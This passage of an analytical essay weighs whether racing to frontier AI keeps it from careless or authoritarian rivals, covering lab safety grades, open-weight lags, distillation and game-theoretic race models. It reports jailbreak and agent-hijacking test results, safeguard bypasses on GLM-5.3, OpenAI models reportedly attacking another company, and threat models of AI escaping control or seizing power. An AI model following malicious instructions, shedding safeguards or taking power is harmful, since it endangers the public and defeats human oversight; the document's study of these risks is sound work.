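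Chinese research on frontier safety is also growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Universities produce much of it. The growth gives Chinese developers more research to draw on, but it is only weak evidence that they use it.

### Meta and xAI

In 2023 the careless rival in this argument was usually another American company, and two American companies still fit that description. Both publish safety frameworks, so their low grades are less due to secrecy than DeepSeek's are.

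xAI has written down thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting them to decisions about release, and no body with the authority to enforce them. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Together with Grok's record, this is direct evidence of poor practice. DeepSeek's failing grade rests partly on poor results in safety tests, but in several areas the reviewers simply had nothing to assess.

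Meta is harder to judge. The reviewers praised its analysis of how its models could cause severe harm, but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and criticised it for not disclosing its thresholds. They thought its written whistleblower protections looked reasonable, but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta scores above every Chinese company in the index, although Z.ai and Alibaba both beat it on current harms.

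### Which models help with harmful requests

Compliance tests avoid the disclosure problem because evaluators can run them without the developer's help. Evaluators ask a model for something dangerous, both plainly and with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the safeguards), and count how often it refuses.

Chinese models vary as widely on these tests as American companies do in the index. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* describes Holistic AI's comparison of several older models. Claude 4.5, GPT-4.5 and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 responded safely more than 99% of the time, compared with 94% for DeepSeek's model and 81% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Claude and MiniMax M2 resisted every jailbreak attempt, GPT-4.5 resisted 97%, DeepSeek 87% and Kimi K2 only 42%. One Chinese company could therefore match the best American safeguards of the time, while another fell far short. These are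 single results from a company that sells testing services, so the exact percentages matter less than the spread.

US government evaluators have been less impressed by Chinese models. CAISI reported in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with mixed results. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop software for cyberattacks. But it appeared to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Academic researchers also found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's R1, mostly with English prompts.

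Concordia AI's tests also favour the leading American developers, and they are a useful check on CAISI's tests because Concordia is based in Beijing. It tracks four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control) and gives each model a risk index. *10 key insights*, an early summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices across all four dangers. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell.

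The trend since then is less reassuring for everyone. In May 2026, Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Willingness to help is only half of the danger, because the model must also be able to help. Given Kimi K3's weak results in the British and American hacking tests, it would have been of limited use to a skilled attacker, however obliging it was. A stronger model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests may do more harm than a weaker one that refuses 81%, if the few answers it does give are much better. As Chinese models catch up, their weaker safeguards will matter more. (For open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, the refusal rate describes the developer's care better than the eventual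 danger.)

There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese companies graded by outsiders are more careless than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There is little evidence that any of those three is more careless than the other two, and none that Z.ai is more careless than xAI.

### The care that governments ask for

The reviewers wrote that Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership, and described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity". For the worse-hands argument, a company's motives matter less than its conduct. If a law makes Z.ai careful, that care still counts, but it depends on what Beijing worries about.

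Chinese officials worry about catastrophic AI risks more than they used to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China had begun to discuss these risks more concretely and, in February 2025, had launched its own counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. It was still investing heavily in AI. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control as a risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

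Chinese resistance to American proposals is weak evidence of carelessness. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks Beijing mainly wants an equal part in setting the standards.

The American government has not always sounded more careful about AI than the Chinese government. During his visit to Washington in September, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and said after the summit that he still intended to outpace China. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither side agreed to slow down. Both men can say such things without acting on them, but an American developer cannot assume that its own government is the more cautious of the two.

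### What an authoritarian lead might do

The strongest reason for preferring American control of frontier AI is political. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch, censor and arrest their opponents, and some of those people refuse. With AI that could read every message and direct machines to act on what it found, rulers would need far fewer people. A government that had lost nearly all its support might then stay in power indefinitely. Abroad, a state with much better AI for hacking, designing weapons or planning battles could coerce its rivals. OpenAI gave this kind of warning about autocratic regimes in 2023.

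The domestic danger is plausible in China's case. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the national standard for testing chatbots lists violations of those values first among the risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes an observer who found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. It then objects that the Communist Party's political goals remain central, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Chinese company can censor its users by conscientiously following its safety rules, which is a good reason not to judge either its care or its role in oppression from a single grade.

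But the Chinese police could monitor citizens with models six months or even two years behind the American frontier. Domestic surveillance is therefore a reason to wish that Beijing had no powerful AI at all, though it gives an American developer much less reason to think that being first would help.

The military danger does depend on a lead, and Bauschard's complaint that the danger of Chinese leadership is more asserted than demonstrated is strongest here. Proponents of the argument would need to show how large a lead is decisive, how quickly a country could turn better models into better weapons, and why nuclear deterrence would not hold. The evidence about lags does not establish these points, and dominance through AGI is still only an assumption of the case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum classed it.

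Defenders can fairly answer that nobody can demonstrate the effects of something that has never happened, and that waiting for proof would be foolish when the loss could be permanent. That answer has some weight if people also apply it to loss of control over advanced AI, which has not happened either and could be just as permanent.

### Who controls the American companies

Whether the rivals would be worse hands also depends on who controls the American companies. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, under a structure that gives those shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of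 their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

This protects Anthropic from investors who would trade safety for speed, but it also leaves outsiders with little power to stop the founders if they make a serious mistake or change their minds. In 2017, OpenAI's co-founders worried about Musk having this kind of control. When Anthropic argues that its rivals would be worse hands, it is partly asking people to trust seven founders and a few trustees.

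Anthropic still had the best governance grade in the index, a B, although the reviewers gave it before the October filing. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisers. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Employees provide an informal check. According to the page carrying Thorbecke's column, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI are worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, and are putting pressure on their companies.

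### What Washington can demand

The US Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract.

The dispute helps the comparison in one way. Anthropic could say no to its own military in public and stay in business. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine Z.ai or Alibaba openly turning down the army on similar grounds. (Both deny American allegations that they support it.)

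The dispute weakens the case in another way. Amodei's condition was that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries, but a democratic government refused to accept a supplier's limits on surveillance and weapons. The government may have objected on principle to a company setting such limits, without planning to cross them. Even so, it can buy from another company, so the effective limits on military uses are those of the least restrictive supplier with a good enough model. The reviewers noted that xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

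A company may not know how its government uses its model. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, describes a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that such a use would not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The reported link does not establish what part the model played in choosing the target. But a developer that cannot find out how the military uses its model is in a poor position to promise that its technology is in better hands.

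The US government can hold models back as well as demand access to them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Whether or not those orders were wise, officials whom the developer did not choose and cannot control also have power over its models.

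The political comparison with Beijing still favours the United States, mainly because people outside the companies and the government can challenge both. A jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety, families are suing OpenAI and Google over suicides, and voters can replace a president. These checks don't depend on developers being virtuous, but they would count for much less if a company or an administration used advanced AI to put itself beyond the reach of courts and elections.

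## Whether staying ahead keeps the technology from others

The efficacy premise holds only if a developer's lead changes what its rivals have or how much harm they can do with it. A lead could do this through denial, where rivals never get a capability; delay, where they get it later than they would have if the leader had not built it; or preparation, where they get it only after other people have had time to protect themselves.

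If even one downloadable model has a capability, staying ahead has not kept that capability from others. Whether staying ahead has delayed them is harder to judge, because the lag between leader and follower does not measure the delay. The follower might have taken longer without the leader's work to learn from. The lag does limit how much time defenders have to prepare, but a long lag helps little if they waste it.

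### How soon open-weight models follow

Open-weight models, the easiest route for malicious users, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index and counted back to the latest date when the world's best model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated the open model as having caught up with an older model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

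That standard is generous to open models, since one can count as caught up while its most likely score is still lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months, which fits better with the 8-point gap between the best open and closed models. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models seem to have fallen slightly further behind. The true gap is probably larger than these figures, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

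In hacking, the gap was longer but has shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 was later tested on would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Each attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

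AISI warned that these lags did not predict how soon open models would match two closed models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability had improved by an unusually large amount. A partial answer came in August with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In those tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

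Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and other testers were a little less impressed with GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it still trailed the leading models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's index of hacking tests and placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those models date from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

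| Ability | Open-weight models | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| General | Best available, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 |

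None of these estimates is as long as a year. For the capabilities that these tests cover, denial has failed.

### Who releases open models and who uses them

Luong found that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven that do so for highly capable models. Western companies also publish weights. The French company Mistral released those of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, The Next Web reported. In December Amazon released Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

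The closed American developers don't release the weights of their best models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, and gpt-oss-120b scored nine points lower on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot and Z.ai, by contrast, have released the weights of their flagship models. Keeping GPT-5 closed therefore stops people from downloading GPT-5, but it doesn't stop them from downloading a similar model half a year later.

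Many people do download these models. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives (modified versions made by others) on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* gives a later count of more than 113,000, more than Meta's and Google's combined. Low prices are much of the reason. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and cost a quarter as much to use, according to Luong.

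In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, which House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes as widespread and hard to track. The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the US, and one of them handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

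The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress paid $5 billion to remove it. They made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their main worry is dependence on China, which is a different problem from Chinese developers reaching the frontier first. But their findings also show a limit to what a lead can achieve. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about holiday bookings has little use for the last six months of progress, and will choose a cheaper model over a better one.

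### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. It loses these options once the weights are public, because people can copy the weights and run the model on machines the developer cannot see. AISI describes this loss as permanent.

A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can undo much of that work by training it further. The House chairmen put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Often, further training isn't even necessary. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

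Z.ai did take some precautions. It delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But only the training is built into the weights, so a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 at home can leave out the screening and monitoring.

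The permanence of a release also has advantages. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and no supplier can later change or withdraw the model. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. These are good reasons to publish a model that isn't very dangerous, but they don't make a mistaken release easier to undo.

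### How a leader's progress reaches its followers

A developer that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers, and a competitor that is behind can train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The copy is imperfect, but the competitor avoids much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

In 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In April the White House warned of industrial-scale campaigns run through proxy accounts, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). According to the same announcement, Cursor's Composer 2 was reportedly built on a model from Moonshot, one of the accused companies. If both reports are true, some capabilities that Chinese companies copied from American models are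 now used in an American product.

In July the head of the White House science office said that Moonshot might have run a covert distillation platform, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). In November the House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Chinese government denies wrongdoing.

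Distillation probably does not explain most of the progress. Lawfare reported that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think it could explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. OpenAI has an interest in blaming copying, which makes his doubt more credible. Luong credits Chinese developers with advances in model design that have since become standard in the industry. Smuggled chips and overseas data centres have also helped them, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes, and neither requires an American model to copy.

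American developers can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts involved. The House chairmen want developers to share more information about threats and want the government to penalise illicit extraction. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is an early sign that such measures work, though the new chip rule may have caused part of the delay.

Theft of the weights would be much worse. A thief would get the whole model, including any capability its developer had considered too dangerous to sell, and could run it without the safeguards that depend on the developer's servers. The lag would shrink from months to the time it takes to copy the files. The public accusations against Moonshot concern a model's outputs, not stolen weights. Still, if RAND was right that no company can yet protect its weights from the most capable state hackers, a developer that builds a dangerous model to keep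 such models out of Beijing's hands may end up helping Beijing get one. The worse-hands argument therefore depends on security, at least where the rival is a state that is good at hacking.

### What a lead can still deny

A leader can at least deny others the best current model. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If followers stay six months behind indefinitely, they will eventually get every capability but will never have the strongest model.

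How much staying ahead helps depends on the danger. Some capabilities are dangerous as soon as a malicious person has them. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, a better model elsewhere protects nobody unless someone has used it to develop a defence. In hacking or war, a better model offers some protection because its owner may find weaknesses before the enemy does. Staying ahead is therefore more likely to help against an authoritarian state than against a terrorist group.

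The US government also tried to deny others the technology when it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, as the Miami Herald reported. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding bugs in code. That is a narrow skill, and AISI's broader tests put GLM-5.2 level with models released before Mythos. But even if foreign customers lost something, within a day they had an alternative whose capabilities were only a few months behind.

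Efforts to keep the technology from others would work better if developers behind the frontier stopped publishing weights, and there are some signs that Chinese companies may do so. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. The House chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A Concordia AI researcher thought Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify delaying an open release on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

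So far the change is modest. Z.ai waited two weeks and then released the weights anyway. If Chinese developers did close their best models, terrorists would find it harder to get one, but the Chinese government would not. American leadership would deserve little of the credit, because the Chinese companies behind it would have made the decision.

### Whether the leader delays anyone

The case for delay depends on whether followers set their own pace or move at the leader's. Suppose first that followers learn so much from the leader that they always match its capabilities five months later. If the leader reaches a dangerous capability in April instead of October, its followers reach it in September instead of the following March. Racing then keeps the capability from no one and exposes everyone to the danger six months sooner, while defenders still get five months to prepare.

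Now suppose that the strongest follower would have reached the capability in March whatever the leader did. If the leader got there the previous April instead of the previous October, defenders would have eleven months to prepare instead of five. In this case racing gains defenders time, although it still doesn't delay the follower.

Real followers are somewhere between the two. Chinese developers need only modest computing power to catch up, which suggests that they learn a lot from the leaders. GLM-5.3 is some evidence for independence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.ai had little opportunity to train on its answers, yet Z.ai released GLM-5.3, with similar skill at building attacks, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai could, however, have learned from other American models, including GPT-5.5 and, from June, Fable 5. Knowing that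 something is possible may also be enough to make a competitor try harder for it. Either way, withholding the model did not noticeably lengthen the lag.

A leader might delay others more effectively by means other than building new models. Protecting model weights, blocking distillation and restricting chip exports all slow followers down, and none of these requires the leader to train its next model faster.

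### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether a lead can be used for preparation. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to trusted organisations so that they could secure their software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and describe this as a head start over attackers.

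Defenders had a head start of about two months before the public could use a model of the same class with safeguards, and between four and five months before criminals could download a comparable one. Anthropic began selling the first, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Z.ai released the weights of the second, GLM-5.3, around the end of August.

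It is less clear whether they used the time well. The 10,000 figure is the number of vulnerabilities found, but each remains open until someone writes a fix and users install it. If defenders closed half of the remaining vulnerabilities every three months, about 3,500 of the 10,000 would still be open after four and a half months, compared with about 9,000 after a delay of two weeks like Z.ai's. The rate is invented, but the example shows why a few months can be worth having but are unlikely to be enough. Mythos Preview may also have contributed less than the total suggests. In June, Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

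Governments were slower to use the warning. In late June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

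By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as evidence against banning open models. Lambert had argued earlier that downloaded weights achieve little without the computing power and tools to run them, according to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and Misguided Open Weight Fearmongering*. He may be right, and Glasswing may also have helped. But a month is a short time to plan, carry out and detect a serious attack, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

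Attackers have already done damage with other open models. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House chairmen cite. Attackers evidently don't need the most capable open model to break into a bank. The breaches show that a bank gains little from a head start if its systems remain easy to enter. They don't show that Glasswing failed, since the vulnerabilities may have had nothing to do with it.

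Open models also help defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that they make cyber defence easier, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. A small company that Anthropic would never have chosen for Glasswing can use GLM-5.3 to check its own software. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. That seems sensible once attackers can download good models, though it is also a reason to give defenders access well before the weights come out.

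Hacking is easier to prepare for than most threats, because a company can often fix software within weeks and send the fix to millions of computers at once. Preparing for an engineered disease means developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and improving the air in buildings, most of which takes years. If an open-weight model that could help an amateur cause a pandemic came out five months after the first closed one, most of that work would still be unfinished.

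## Whether racing adds more danger than it averts

A developer that races to keep frontier AI from worse hands makes its rival less likely to get there first, but leaves itself less time to make its own systems safe. The proportionality premise holds that the danger it averts is greater than the danger it adds. A simple sum puts the two together:

total risk = (chance that the rival wins × risk if the rival wins) + (chance that the developer wins × risk if the developer wins)

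Here "winning" means being first to build AI powerful enough to determine what happens next. "Risk" means the chance of a catastrophe, either because the AI escapes human control or because its owner uses it to dominate everyone else.

### An invented example

Suppose the rival wins half the time if the developer does not race. The risk is 30% if the rival wins and 5% if the developer does, so the total risk is 17.5%. If the developer races, the rival wins only 20% of the time, but haste raises the developer's own risk to 15%. The total is then 18%, so racing is slightly worse. If haste raised the developer's own risk only to 10%, the total would be 14% and racing would be better. The two options are equal when haste raises the developer's own risk to a little over 14%.

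| Invented case | Rival wins | Risk if rival wins | Risk if developer wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 50% | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Racing, with much more risk of its own | 20% | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| Racing, with a little more risk of its own | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| The same, but the rival grows more careless | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| The same, but racing barely holds the rival back | 40% | 30% | 10% | 18% |
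| No racing, against an almost equally careful rival | 50% | 6% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Racing, against an almost equally careful rival | 20% | 6% | 10% | 9.2% |

If racing raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and the developer's risk is 5% while its rival's is 30%, racing lowers the overall risk by 7.5 percentage points before counting any risk from haste. But the extra risk from haste applies every time the developer wins, which is now 80% of the time. Adding 10 points to the developer's risk therefore raises the overall risk by 8 points, and adding 5 raises it by 4.

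Even in the example's favourable case, the benefit of racing disappears if the rival responds by taking more risks, so that its own risk rises from 30% to 50%. It also disappears if racing cuts the rival's chance only to 40%. When the rival is nearly as careful as the developer, almost any increase in the developer's own risk outweighs the benefit of racing. Outside graders see little difference between OpenAI's safety practices and Google DeepMind's, so neither has a good case for racing the other.

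How much racing lowers the rival's chance of winning depends partly on how much luck affects the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race with reduced safety (0.85 instead of 1) or hold back. By its formula, a country that races alone against an equal raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the outcome depends mostly on effort. If the technology is ten times as unpredictable, the country's chance rises only to 54%, a small gain for giving up 15% of its safety.

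The sum also leaves out any risk from the second system. If the rival builds its own system a few months later and can still cause a catastrophe with it, the world faces both risks. With risks of 30% and 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 33.5%. If haste raises the 5% to 10%, that chance rises to 37%. Racing can reduce the total risk only where being first protects people from whoever comes second, and it probably doesn't protect them from a danger such as an amateur with a pathogen.

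### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of how a race affects safety. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds the first AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

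The teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows its own skill or any other team's, the two effects balance at a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If the maximum skill and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. With two teams, halving the enmity removes the danger, because neither team gains enough from winning to justify any risk.

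When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if its enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if its enmity is 1. The more a developer dreads its rival's success, the more risk it will take to prevent that success. This is a problem for the worse-hands argument when the rival is an authoritarian state, because the people most convinced by the argument have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

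Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they could have given the teams different levels of enmity or let the race unfold over time. The model also leaves out the fact that customers pay for reliable products, so safety does not always slow a company down. But the best objection is that no team in the model is inherently more careless than another. If one of two teams drops out, the remaining team has nobody to beat and takes every precaution. People who make the worse-hands argument expect that team to be careless or oppressive even without a rival. The model therefore explains why a race is dangerous, but a careful developer cannot use it to decide whether to leave.

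In a newer model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar result about the number of companies. As more companies enter the race, each shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed. In both models, founding another company as an alternative to the existing ones, as the founders of OpenAI and xAI did, usually makes the race more dangerous, unless the newcomer is much more careful than the others or makes them more careful.

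Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the reverse effect. People played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. This result comes from exploratory analyses of a game, and the players were volunteers rather than companies with lawyers and safety teams. Still, both findings suggest that racing makes the rival more careless, as in the fourth row of the table.

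### When everyone thinks they are the safest

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers' fear of AI may not slow them down at all, and can even speed them up.

In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets the prize if the system is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying subtracts 1 point from a player's payoff, the prize adds 10, a disaster subtracts 100 from each player's payoff, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A player who deploys first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13. If the rival deploys first, the player gets no prize and still faces the disaster, for an expected −20. Deploying first therefore has a large expected loss, but it is 7 points smaller than the loss from letting the rival deploy first.

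Making the disaster twice as bad changes the two figures to −33 and −40. The difference is still 7, because the player faces the same disaster either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

If each player instead believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival go first has an expected value of −30, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 7 to 17. The extra 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the difference in safety multiplied by the harm from a disaster, so it grows as the disaster gets worse. In this example, a player would deploy even if AGI had no value, just to stop the other from doing it. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as developers who justify going faster on the grounds that they are more competent at safety.

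At most one of the players can be right that it is the safer one. If one is right and its rival is about to deploy, going first does reduce the danger, and the worse-hands argument holds. But a player that wrongly believes it is safer has the same reason to hurry.

Tan assumes two similar players, a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a disaster that hurts both equally. Tan also assumes that if one player does not deploy, the other will, which is the most questionable assumption. If both could wait while safety research continued, the comparison would be between −13 now and something better later, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND found in an earlier model that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the decision before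 a race has started. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who let two companies choose how fast to advance and also found that a high enough risk rules out racing. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their systems can do.

Tan predicted that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it changed what the players stood to gain or lose. Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this prediction. OpenAI paused some training after its models attacked another company, and Anthropic later delayed a major training run. So fear of a disaster can slow a leading developer, at least for a while. But both companies want shared rules before they slow down much further, as one would expect from Tan's model.

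### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader case that doesn't depend on one particular model of competition. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five largely separate ways, where a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI could seize power, or a person could use obedient AI to take over. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A series of disruptions could bring down the systems that societies depend on, or people could gradually hand over so much power to AI that they couldn't take it back.

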